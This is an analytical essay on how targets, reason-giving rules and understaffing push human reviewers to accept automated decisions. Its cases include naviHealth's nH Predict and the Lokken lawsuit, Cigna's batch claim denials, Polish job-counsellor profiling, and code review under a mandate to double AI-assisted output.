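The targets left very little room for stays longer than the tool projected. Suppose a coordinator has 27 patients, as one in the STAT articles did, and the tool projects 17 days for each, or 459 days in total. A 3% target allows about 14 extra days for the whole group, and a 1% target allows fewer than five. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past the projected stay of 13.2 days. Under a 1% target, absorbing those 16 days would take about 1,600 projected days, or some 120 patients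 with the same projected stay.

Early departures help offset long stays. The 2023 goal included "short stays", in which patients chose to recover at home or soon went back to hospital. If naviHealth counted these at their actual length, a patient who deteriorated and returned to hospital on day three would have improved the coordinator's figure.

Even if the tool were right on average, many conscientious coordinators would exceed the limit. If, for illustration, individual stays varied around the projection with a standard deviation of eight days, chance alone would put a group of 27 patients over a 3% target about 37% of the time and over a 1% target about 46% of the time. Over a year the same coordinator would see about 580 patients, and the chance variation would partly average out. She would miss the 3% target in about 6% of years and the 1% target in about 30%, so the tighter target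 would make her roughly five times as likely to fail in a given year, even if her decisions had not changed.

She can lower that risk by seeking fewer extensions. As STAT describes the target, only stays that exceed it count against her, so she gains nothing from giving a patient the extra days he needs.

### What happened to staff who missed it

Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the additional days. Others said that managers pushed back when employees tried to extend a stay past the predicted date, and asked those who did so repeatedly whether they needed retraining. Managers were thus treating disagreement with the tool as a lack of skill, although these employees were licensed clinicians and some had years of rehabilitation experience.

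Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who lost her job in the spring of 2023, was the only former coordinator who gave her name. She said naviHealth dismissed her for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her caseload. Her dismissal doesn't show that missing the length-of-stay target alone would get someone fired. But the pressure not to deviate depends on what reviewers expect to happen to them, so coordinators who believed the warnings had a reason to comply whether or not naviHealth would have carried them out.

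A company spokesperson gave a quite different account, saying that the 1% figure used company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. If a coordinator missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons. The company said it did not apply the figure to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it in isolation. Yet the 2023 goal appeared in a document on a single coordinator's performance, and a presentation to staff tracked results against it month by month. These documents support the former employees' account of how closely managers followed the number, but they don't establish how often anyone faced consequences for missing it.

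Managers also monitored appeals. A patient who contests the end of payment usually stays several more days during the appeal, which pushes the length of stay further above the projection. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that she had too many appeals and asking whether she had found out why patients were appealing. In principle, counting appeals could discourage a company from denying care too readily, because patients are more likely to appeal a poor denial. In Lynch's account, managers instead wanted her to explain the prediction better so that fewer patients would object. NaviHealth said it asked about appeals to find problems it could solve, not to interfere with anyone's rights.

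### How cases reached the physician

UnitedHealth argues in its defence that only physicians deny coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a care coordinator may approve further coverage, but if she can't determine that the care is medically necessary, she refers the case to a medical director, who is a licensed physician. The company says medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

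On paper, this arrangement favours the patient, since one clinician can approve care but a refusal takes a second. The reported target weakens that protection because it applies to the coordinator, who can approve care but can't deny it. Any extra days she approves count against her figure, but if she refers the case, someone else decides and the stay may end on time. The target can therefore increase denials even though it doesn't apply to the people who make them.

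The target can also shape what the physician sees. Coordinators assembled the medical records, ran the algorithm and decided whether to press for more care or recommend a denial. The physician then made the final decision on a case that a coordinator working under the target had already declined to approve. UnitedHealth acknowledges in its memorandum that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing medical necessity, but adds that the coordinators remain responsible for the schedule. According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth directed coordinators to time those reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day the tool had projected.

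The coordinators' filtering does not explain every denial. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physicians were ending payment for patients the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor conceded that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told STAT that the company knew of no such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document in a case.

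Coordinators who see their recommendations rejected may stop making them. Lynch and the other former coordinators said that physicians refused most of the extension requests they dared to make. The records would then show fewer disagreements between coordinators and physicians, which a reviewer might mistake for agreement.

In an earlier case, a physician cited the tool's prediction in written reasons. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Two days before her insurer, Security Health Plan, issued its denial, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate in asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The insurer stopped paying on day 17, when she still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".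 The case predates both UnitedHealth's ownership and the reported targets, so it cannot be evidence of their effect, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool plays no part in coverage decisions.

### Cases that staff could not approve

NaviHealth also did not let its front-line staff approve some requests for prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to agree to care before it begins. Documents obtained by Ross and Herman show that front-line clinicians had to send certain types of request straight to a physician, including those for most permanent nursing home residents, people whose dementia affected their therapy, and people with wounds.

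A nurse who thought such a request plainly met Medicare's criteria could not approve it herself. One current and one former employee said physicians usually refused these requests. Neither employee knew the denial rates, and naviHealth said it did not know them either.

The company said that these patients had more complex conditions and that decisions about their coverage required a physician's expertise. This is a reasonable ground for a second opinion, since a dementia patient may gain little from a therapy that depends on following instructions, and a nurse may be less able than a physician to judge this. But naviHealth withdrew the restrictions in November 2023, shortly before federal auditors were due to examine how insurers reviewed claims. It said that the timing was unrelated to the scrutiny and that an internal review had found front-line staff could handle more of these approvals.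 If so, at least some of the cases had not needed a physician.

One employee said of the change that their employer had "tied our hands so tight" before suddenly "giving us freedom to approve stuff". Withdrawing the rule comes close to the counterfactual test for induced acceptance, since the same clinicians went on handling the same kinds of request without it. If approvals for nursing-home residents rose sharply in the following weeks, while the residents' condition on arrival stayed the same, the rule had probably been reducing approvals. Nobody has published those figures. Staff could still approve the residents only if another algorithmic tool, InterQual, classified them as meeting the criteria.

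The front-line staff had also used nH Predict at this stage. According to the current employee, naviHealth stopped using it to screen requests in the summer of 2023. UnitedHealth states in its memorandum that coordinators have not used it for any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, which implies that they had used it before then. The company maintains that its physicians never relied on it to deny such a request.

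### The company's reasons

UnitedHealth calls nH Predict a guide that helps families and nursing homes plan for discharge. Such a guide is useful because people who know that a patient will probably go home in two weeks can order a ramp or arrange home care in time. Most patients would rather be at home, where they also run a lower risk of infection. Nursing homes have long had a financial incentive to keep patients for as long as somebody pays. An outside analyst who criticised UnitedHealth's approach told STAT that there was still "undeniably waste" in traditional Medicare.

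A length-of-stay target can help to remove waste. Patrick Conway, who ran the UnitedHealth division responsible for naviHealth, favoured the management methods of the carmaker Toyota, which aim to eliminate work that adds no value. In a 2022 paper, he and his colleagues reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the saving came from cutting days that patients did not need.

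A target for agreement with a forecast is a poor way to find out whether the forecast is right. If coordinators match patients' stays to the projections, the projections will look accurate. A tool that underestimated every recovery by three days could achieve a near-perfect record if staff sent everyone home three days early. If naviHealth adds these shortened stays to the records it uses for later predictions, those predictions may repeat the error. To learn whether the tool was right, the company would have to look at something it did not set a target for, such as how many patients fell or went back to hospital after leaving.

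Staff also had a training document with instructions for answering nursing homes that disagreed. If a nurse argued that it was unsafe for a patient to leave, coordinators were to explain that the projection came from a comparison with similar patients, adjusted for severity, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said that the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question is fair, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever disagrees with the tool, without requiring anyone to show that the comparison fits the patient.

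### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023, on the day STAT reported the 1% target, two families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The case is named after Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

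The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the companies used nH Predict in place of medical professionals and limited employees' discretion through the 1% target. The plaintiffs cite STAT's articles for the target and the discipline, so their allegations do not independently confirm what Ross and Herman reported. An Optum spokesperson, quoted in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's), said the lawsuit "has no merit".

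In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had told its members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about claims, and the question now is whether they did.

That question does not fit pressured review well. The plaintiffs contend that software replaced the doctors, while UnitedHealth replies that a doctor decided every denial. If the former coordinators are right about the target, clinicians may have made the decisions, as the contract promised, but with strong reasons from their employer to follow the tool's output. The court has not decided whether that would breach the contract.

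The two sides then disputed what evidence the company had to hand over. UnitedHealth opposed giving the plaintiffs the performance measures for care coordinators, arguing that coordinators do not deny coverage, so their targets could not show that physicians had relied on nH Predict. It had offered the criteria for assessing medical directors and documents to show that the directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

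Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins did not accept that distinction between coordinators and physicians. Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, March 9, 2026) held that documents about the coordinators were "directly relevant". She ordered the company to produce documents dating back to November 2017 on performance evaluation, pay and discipline for all coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. UnitedHealthcare started using nH Predict in July 2019, so the plaintiffs can compare incentives before and after.

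She also ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company must disclose what it expected to save on post-acute care by buying naviHealth, and how its AI Review Board oversaw the tool.

Elkins denied some of the plaintiffs' requests. She refused to order disclosure of the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees because the plaintiffs had not shown a need strong enough to outweigh the employees' privacy. She also refused requests for the tool's source code, its underlying data, the medical guidelines behind it, the companies' overall value and profits, and documents from internal investigations. Without the code and data, the plaintiffs' experts will find it harder to measure how accurate nH Predict is. But the documents on targets and discipline are more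 useful for finding out whether staff felt free to disagree with the tool.

The order contains no finding that UnitedHealth did what the plaintiffs allege. Elkins expressly left open whether nH Predict "is used to make coverage determinations". She referred to a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the tool. Because it began using both together, we can't tell how much the algorithm contributed to the increase.

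The case is still undecided and should be ready for trial in about December 2027. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In August 2026 the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that the company could have raised this defence in 2023 (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026).

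### Why appeals won are not an error rate

The plaintiffs claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", a figure that has become much better known than the rest of their case. They base it on an allegation that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or by administrative law judges. Even if this is true, the tool's error rate could be much lower, or the denials could be wrong in ways the figure doesn't capture.

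Patients with strong evidence and a determined relative are more likely to appeal a denial, so appealed denials are not representative of the rest. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers together denied 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Of every 100 denials, then, roughly 12 were appealed and 10 were overturned. The success rate on appeal is therefore compatible with an overall error rate anywhere from about 10%, if the 88 unappealed denials were all correct, to about 98%, if none were.

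An appeal also tests the denial rather than the forecast. Suppose the tool projects 17 days, the insurer stops paying on day 17, and an appeal establishes that the patient needed skilled care until day 20. The denial was wrong, but a forecast that misses by three days may still be quite good. Conversely, if the tool projects 17 days for someone who needs 40 and a coordinator approves the extra time, the forecast was badly wrong but there is no denial to appeal.

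Those who hear appeals sometimes disagree. When UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for Dolores Millam's care after she broke her leg, the outside organisation that reviewed the denial upheld it. A judge later found that she had still been "a safety risk" and ordered payment in full.

The plaintiffs support their other well-known figure, that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, with a footnote to a study of the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces, which cover a different population. The 12% figure is closer to their case, but it concerns requests to approve care in advance, whereas Lokken's insurer stopped paying partway through his stay.

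High reversal rates are still a bad sign for the human review. A physician is supposed to examine each of these cases before the denial, so if most contested denials are overturned, physicians were not catching much in the first review. The cause could be pressure, haste or a different reading of Medicare's rules.

### Reasons for one choice or for both

The hypothetical benefits office has a more familiar rule, which requires a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The more work the explanation takes, the more the rule discourages rejections. Judges in Kentucky had to write only a brief phrase and continued to depart from bail recommendations often, whereas the clerk must complete a twenty-minute form, which leaves her time for only four rejections a day.

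Requiring a supervisor's sign-off makes it harder to reject an automated decision, because two people must agree to reject it but only one is needed to accept it. If the clerk identifies six errors and her supervisor backs her on five of them, one error she caught still goes through. She may also learn which rejections her supervisor dislikes and stop proposing them. Sign-off can also serve as a check on the automated system. At naviHealth, a physician must approve every denial, which puts the extra step on the decision that can hurt the patient most. This would be a valuable safeguard if no target worked against it.

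The best defence of one-sided rules is that they promote consistency and leave an audit trail. Without such rules, two claimants with the same circumstances may get different answers because one clerk is more generous, or more suspicious, than another. Having to explain a decision makes a reviewer think twice before acting on a whim or a prejudice. It also gives managers a record of where people disagree with the system, which they need to correct either one. Disagreements are usually rare, so recording only those takes little time. In the clerk's office, six explanations would cover every case where a person noticed something wrong, and writing up the other 34 might seem a waste of her time.

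An audit of rejections can find only the mistakes that somebody tried to correct. Suppose a system makes forty proposals, six of them wrong, and a clerk rejects four of the wrong ones but accepts the other two because she has no time left for the forms. The records won't distinguish those two from the 34 correct proposals. Managers would see four rejections in forty and might conclude that the system was right 90% of the time, when the true figure was 85%. If they make it harder to disagree, the system will appear to perform better.

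Requiring reasons for following a recommendation as well as for departing from it removes this distortion, at least in theory. In the bail example, a fixed burden for departing from a recommendation to jail halved the judge's threshold for jailing. If following the recommendation is equally burdensome, the threshold returns to its original level, because a burden she bears either way can't affect her choice.

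It need not take more time either. The clerk has 80 minutes left after reading her files, enough for a two-minute note on each of the forty decisions. The office could instead draw four files at random after she has decided all forty and ask for a full twenty-minute explanation of each. This would also take 80 minutes, and she couldn't reduce that time by accepting proposals. But most of her rejections would then go unexplained, so an office that wants a record of every disagreement would do better with the short notes.

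Short notes can easily become a formality. A reviewer who accepts a proposal can copy the system's reason, while one who rejects it has to find her own, so rejecting may take more work even when the form is the same. Hospital staff already receive reasons of this kind from insurers. Amanda Ford, who arranges rehabilitation for patients leaving a Massachusetts hospital, told Ross and Herman that she always got the same "canned response", that the patient could manage with a lower level of care. A useful reason for accepting would have to mention something in the file other than the score, such as that a nursing-home patient climbed a flight of stairs on Tuesday without help.

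Since 2024, federal regulators have not allowed Medicare Advantage insurers to end payment based on a predicted length of stay alone. A clinician must reassess the patient first. The insurer therefore needs grounds for following the prediction as well as for departing from it.

If a deployer takes consistency to mean that similar claimants receive similar treatment, it needs clerks to give reasons both when they accept the system's decision and when they reject it, because it can't properly compare those cases otherwise. Requiring reasons only for rejections will work better if the aim is for every clerk to give the same answer as the system. But an office with that aim has little use for a clerk's judgement, and it should not tell claimants that her review protects them.

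## Too many cases, too little time, too few staff

An employer that wants reviewers to agree with a system can grade them on agreement, as naviHealth reportedly did. It can get much the same result, without a target or a rule against disagreeing, by employing too few reviewers. They may still reject any proposal, but they don't have time to work out which ones they should reject.

### Thirty seconds a case

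Suppose an office has 12 reviewers who each have six hours a day for reviewing. Together they have 12 × 6 × 60 = 4,320 minutes a day. If the system sends them 8,640 cases a day, they have 30 seconds for each. A real check, in which the reviewer opens the file and compares it with the proposal, might take six minutes. At that speed the team can check 720 cases a day, or 8.3% of the total. To check them all, the office would need 144 reviewers.

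The number of errors the 12 reviewers find depends on how they divide their time. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, which makes 432 errors a day, and a six-minute check always finds the error. If the reviewers check 720 cases picked at random and accept the rest unread, they will find 36 errors on an average day. If they give every case 30 seconds and notice one error in ten at that speed, they will find about 43. If they instead check the 720 cases most likely to be wrong, and half of the errors fall among them, they will find 216. But another 216 people will still get a wrong decision, and nobody will have checked 7,920 of the cases. An office that works this way should tell the people whose cases went unchecked that a machine decided.

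Rejecting a proposal takes extra time here, as it does for the clerk with her forms. Each rejection takes ten minutes, enough time for 20 other cases. If all 12 reviewers insisted on six minutes per case, 7,920 cases would be waiting at the end of the first day and 39,600 at the end of the week. Even a conscientious reviewer has a decent reason to hurry, because many of those cases belong to people who need the money.

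Most of the acceptances in this office are induced, including the correct ones, because the reviewers never judged the cases themselves. The same calculation applies to any queue, from benefit claims to military targets.

### Where the saving comes from

An office can end up in this position by accident, for example after a sudden rise in applications, or by design. Suppose its staff took 20 minutes to decide each case by hand before it bought the system, so it needed 480 people for 8,640 cases a day. If the system proposes each decision and a person spends six minutes checking it, the office needs only 144. It can therefore cut 336 posts and still have a person check every case, which is a good reason to automate.

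If the business case is based on 12 reviewers being enough, the office saves another 132 salaries, entirely by reducing the checking. Once the finance department has removed those salaries from next year's budget, the office can't review its cases properly without overspending. The budget therefore limits reviewers to 30 seconds per case, regardless of the office's policy on human oversight.

Anyone with the staffing plan can work out before the system goes live whether reviewers will have enough time, by multiplying the expected number of cases by the minutes each check takes and comparing the result with the reviewers' paid hours. The hard part is agreeing on how long a check takes. Thirty seconds may be enough to confirm that two dates of birth match, but it is far too short to decide whether someone is fit for work. Before a deployer can claim to have enough staff, it therefore has to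 specify what reviewers are supposed to verify.

### An experiment with a 30-second limit

The arithmetic shows that reviewers have little time, but people might cope by concentrating harder. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested this with 302 American crowdworkers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People get about 55% of these judgements right, barely better than chance, so the participants had good reason to want advice.

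Each participant judged 24 hotel reviews, half of them fake. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's advice, and then confirmed or changed their answer. The advice was wrong for half of the reviews. After two practice rounds, participants received no feedback on their answers.

The payment rule changed after every eight hotel reviews, in random order:

- In the baseline condition, participants earned a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer.
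- Under money pressure, they earned the same bonus but also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer.
- Under time pressure, they earned the 50 cents only if they gave the correct answer within 30 seconds. They could still answer after that, but without a bonus, while an on-screen timer counted into negative numbers.

Haduong and Smith also divided the participants into three groups. One saw only the system's advice. Another saw the hotel review with the words that had influenced the system highlighted. The third read a short explanation by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to justify whatever answer the system gave, so even a wrong answer could come with a fluent explanation.

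Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how people use advice that is wrong half the time, so Haduong and Smith added two other measures. The first is how often participants switched to the correct answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often they kept their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always follows the AI would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, while someone who always ignores it would score the reverse.

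Money pressure had mixed effects. Participants who stood to lose 80 cents spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Without an explanation, they were 6% worse at resisting bad advice than in the baseline condition. With ChatGPT's explanations, they were 8% worse at resisting bad advice and 5% worse at taking good advice. With highlighted words, they took good advice more often and resisted bad advice about as well as before. Of these changes, Haduong and Smith report only the 8% drop as statistically significant.

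The time limit did clearer harm. It lowered both scores in the two groups that saw explanations, although the drops were statistically significant only in the group that read ChatGPT's explanations. In the group with no explanation, it mainly weakened resistance to bad advice. Participants took about 20 seconds per hotel review with the limit and about 30 without it. They could have used ten more seconds without penalty, so the harm came more from rushing than from a lack of time.

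One participant admitted to having "ended up relying on the AI's decision" whenever the timer was running. Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made people rely more on the advice. But greater reliance alone would have made people better at taking good advice and worse at resisting bad advice, and the participants who saw explanations became worse at both. This suggests that they had more trouble telling good advice from bad under time pressure, a problem that a warning not to trust the machine too much would not fix.

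The researchers paid participants for being right, not for agreeing with the AI, and nobody penalised them for contradicting it. The time limit was therefore harmful even without a penalty for disagreement. An office that also penalises disagreement may see a larger effect, but the experiment didn't test that combination. The participants also had almost no skill at the task, and the advice was far worse than anything an office would knowingly buy. Experienced reviewers may cope better with stress, though they also have more knowledge that they could fail to use when they rush.

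### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the health insurer Cigna reviewed claims. The company had drawn up a list, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses. If the test or procedure in a claim didn't match the diagnosis, software marked the claim for denial and sent it to one of Cigna's medical directors. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

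According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, compared with 30,000 hours at six minutes per claim. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Reviewing each for six minutes would have taken her more than eight times the total number of hours in those two months. Every month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard with the number of PxDx cases each had handled.

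Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director then reviews it. Former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Paying a small bill was therefore cheaper than denying it, until PxDx made denials cheap. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who developed the system for Cigna, told the reporters that manual review of each denial would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors.

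A company presentation shows how Cigna calculated such savings in advance. In 2014 it was considering adding a test for nerve damage to the list, which it later did. At the time, it paid for every such test without looking at the file. Officials estimated that with the test on the list, Cigna would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim. If an ordinary review costs even $200, reviewing those claims would cost about $3.6 million, more than the company expected to save. The cost of a review is a rough figure from former executives, but at anything above $135, the plan makes financial sense only if nobody reads the files.

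Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give further details. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after patients have received care, so they don't stop anyone from getting treatment. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, replied that the company had been paying these claims before the system existed.

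Patients whose claims are denied still have to pay the bill or appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, owed $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members have since sued the company in California, alleging that it fails to review claims thoroughly and fairly as state rules require.

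Muney says in defence of the list that it only picks out claims Cigna has a right to refuse, for care that patients don't need or that might harm them. He may be right about many of them, since a simple matching rule can be accurate, but then the doctor's signature adds nothing. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims came without basic information such as the patient's race and gender. A doctor in that position can't form a medical opinion however much time she has, so more time would help only if Cigna also gave her the patient's file.

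### Job counsellors in Poland

Polish job counsellors almost never changed the computer's result, even though they met the unemployed person face to face. The profiling tool used 24 questions. Counsellors asked 16 of them in the interview, and the answers to the other eight came from existing records. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report from ministry statistics that the average interview in December 2014 lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

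Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014. The reform gave the job centres this new task but no more staff. Shortly after the launch, one understaffed office was interviewing 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each. Those interviews alone would fill one person's working day of seven to eight hours.

A counsellor who disagreed with a profile could change it, but she had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that the system recorded every change. Counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one, so many knew how and were sometimes willing.

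According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the decision to abolish the system, staff mostly lacked the time to consider each result in detail and feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska mention the time it took to write a justification and the possibility that the ministry would check it. The shortage of time and the effort and risk of changing a result both discouraged staff from making changes, and the 0.58% figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

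Satisfaction with the tool is an unlikely explanation. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% of them wanted the government to change it.

However, counsellors also influenced the computer's decision in the other 99.4% of cases, because they chose which answers to enter. The form listed 22 reasons why a person might find it hard to take up work, and homelessness was not among them. For a homeless person, some counsellors entered "too much competition" and others entered "health restrictions". Staff at one office said that, whatever the score, they made sure homeless people ended up in the third profile, which offered the least help.

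The ministry had made it slow and risky to change a result but easy to change an answer, so counsellors exercised some of their judgement when entering answers, where they didn't have to justify it. The unemployed person couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked. A low override rate can therefore mean either that counsellors accepted the computer's results or that they had already influenced them through the answers. AlgorithmWatch adds that in many offices the computer's result was final, while in others it was only one part of a wider assessment.

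### Code review under a mandate to double output

In software companies, large numbers of cases can come from the reviewers' own colleagues. A programmer normally submits a change to the company's software as a "pull request", which another programmer reads before the change becomes part of the product. AI tools now write much of this code, and some employers require their use. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, calls effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of its staff, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools.

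*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (changes accepted into the software) per engineer within a year. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output changed little when the goal was announced. It grew as individual developers started using AI and then used it more, so the goal raised output mainly by getting developers to adopt the tools.

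The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, and the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. The next table applies the human review percentages to 100 pull requests before the mandate and the corresponding 310 after it.

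| What a human reviewer did | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the change and wrote a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | about 50 | about 150 |
| Did not review it | 11 | about 99 |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, since a good change needs no comment. But reviewers' time did not increase in proportion to the number of changes, and most of the extra changes went through with a silent approval or no human review at all. This was partly due to company policy, since late in the period the company began automatically approving some changes after an AI review.

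Over-trust in AI does not explain the pattern well. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. The labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. The comparison is not conclusive, because the company applied the labels, possibly to its safer changes. Still, it suggests that when reviewers looked at AI-written code, they checked it at least as carefully as other code, and that the shortage of time reduced review of all code.

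The share of pull requests that the company merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share of reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, stayed flat or declined a little. Reverts would have risen if reviewers had suddenly begun to approve many changes that broke the product, so the flat rate is good evidence that this didn't happen.

The data on reverts are much weaker evidence that the lost reviews didn't matter. A developer reverts a change only after somebody has noticed the fault and traced it, and may prefer to fix it with a new change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes dealt with old faults or new ones, but they found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Some problems, such as a security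 hole or a part of the program that nobody understands, also take longer to appear than the ten months between the mandate and the end of the study.

The flat rate could also mean that human review had never caught much, or that the AI reviewers caught the same faults. The company could find out by giving programmers plenty of time to review a random sample of unreviewed changes and counting the faults they find.

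This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, but the trend is similar elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. Longer changes explain some of the fall, because the same number of comments on twice as much code halves the figure.

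*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests that people write with AI in open-source projects close without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. These contributors may have taken on simpler tasks, but they also know the code least, so a project would normally want to check their work more carefully.

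Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code on their own, often ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and pull-request figures don't count these approvals. Suppose an agent asks 40 times an hour and a developer needs 30 seconds to understand each request. She would spend 20 minutes of every hour on permissions. If she also has to double her output, she has a strong reason to approve the requests unread or switch them off. Nearly all of them will be harmless, so she will rarely see a bad result.

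### When nobody can do the work by hand

A shortage of reviewers can lead to a worse one over several years. When reviewers override few decisions, a system can look more accurate than it is, as with the clerk's rejections, and an office may then decide it can manage with fewer people. If it cuts its reviewers from 12 to eight, each case gets 20 seconds instead of 30. The reviewers then find fewer errors, and the system looks even more accurate in the next report on overrides.

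*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an opinion article that draws on its author's own experiments, links tools that give direct answers to growing reliance over time. When such a tool later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious errors. An office that buys a system to save time will usually want one that gives direct answers.

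Skills can fade in the same way. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After several months of routinely using AI, the doctors found growths less often in procedures without it than they had before. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, but they worry that someone who has to take over from a machine needs the skill immediately and has no time to relearn it. New staff are worse off because they have only ever checked the system's proposals and never learned the skill.

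Suppose the 12 reviewers in the earlier example discover that the system has been miscalculating everybody's income. Deciding a case by hand takes 20 minutes, if they still remember how. Together they can decide 216 of each day's 8,640 cases, or 2.5%, so a single day's cases would take them 40 working days. Any one of them can still reject a single proposal, but the office can no longer reject the system because it has nothing to replace it with. Its managers are now in the reviewers' position and have to accept results they know to be unreliable.

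This sequence is an inference from separate pieces of evidence, and organisations don't always reach its end. Poland abolished its profiling system in 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against it. The job centres could go on without the score because they still employed counsellors who interviewed unemployed people themselves. The software company's developers could presumably also go back to writing code by hand, but at about half their present output. AI now writes about 90% of the company's pull requests, and the longer that continues, the fewer people will know the code well enough to change it without help.

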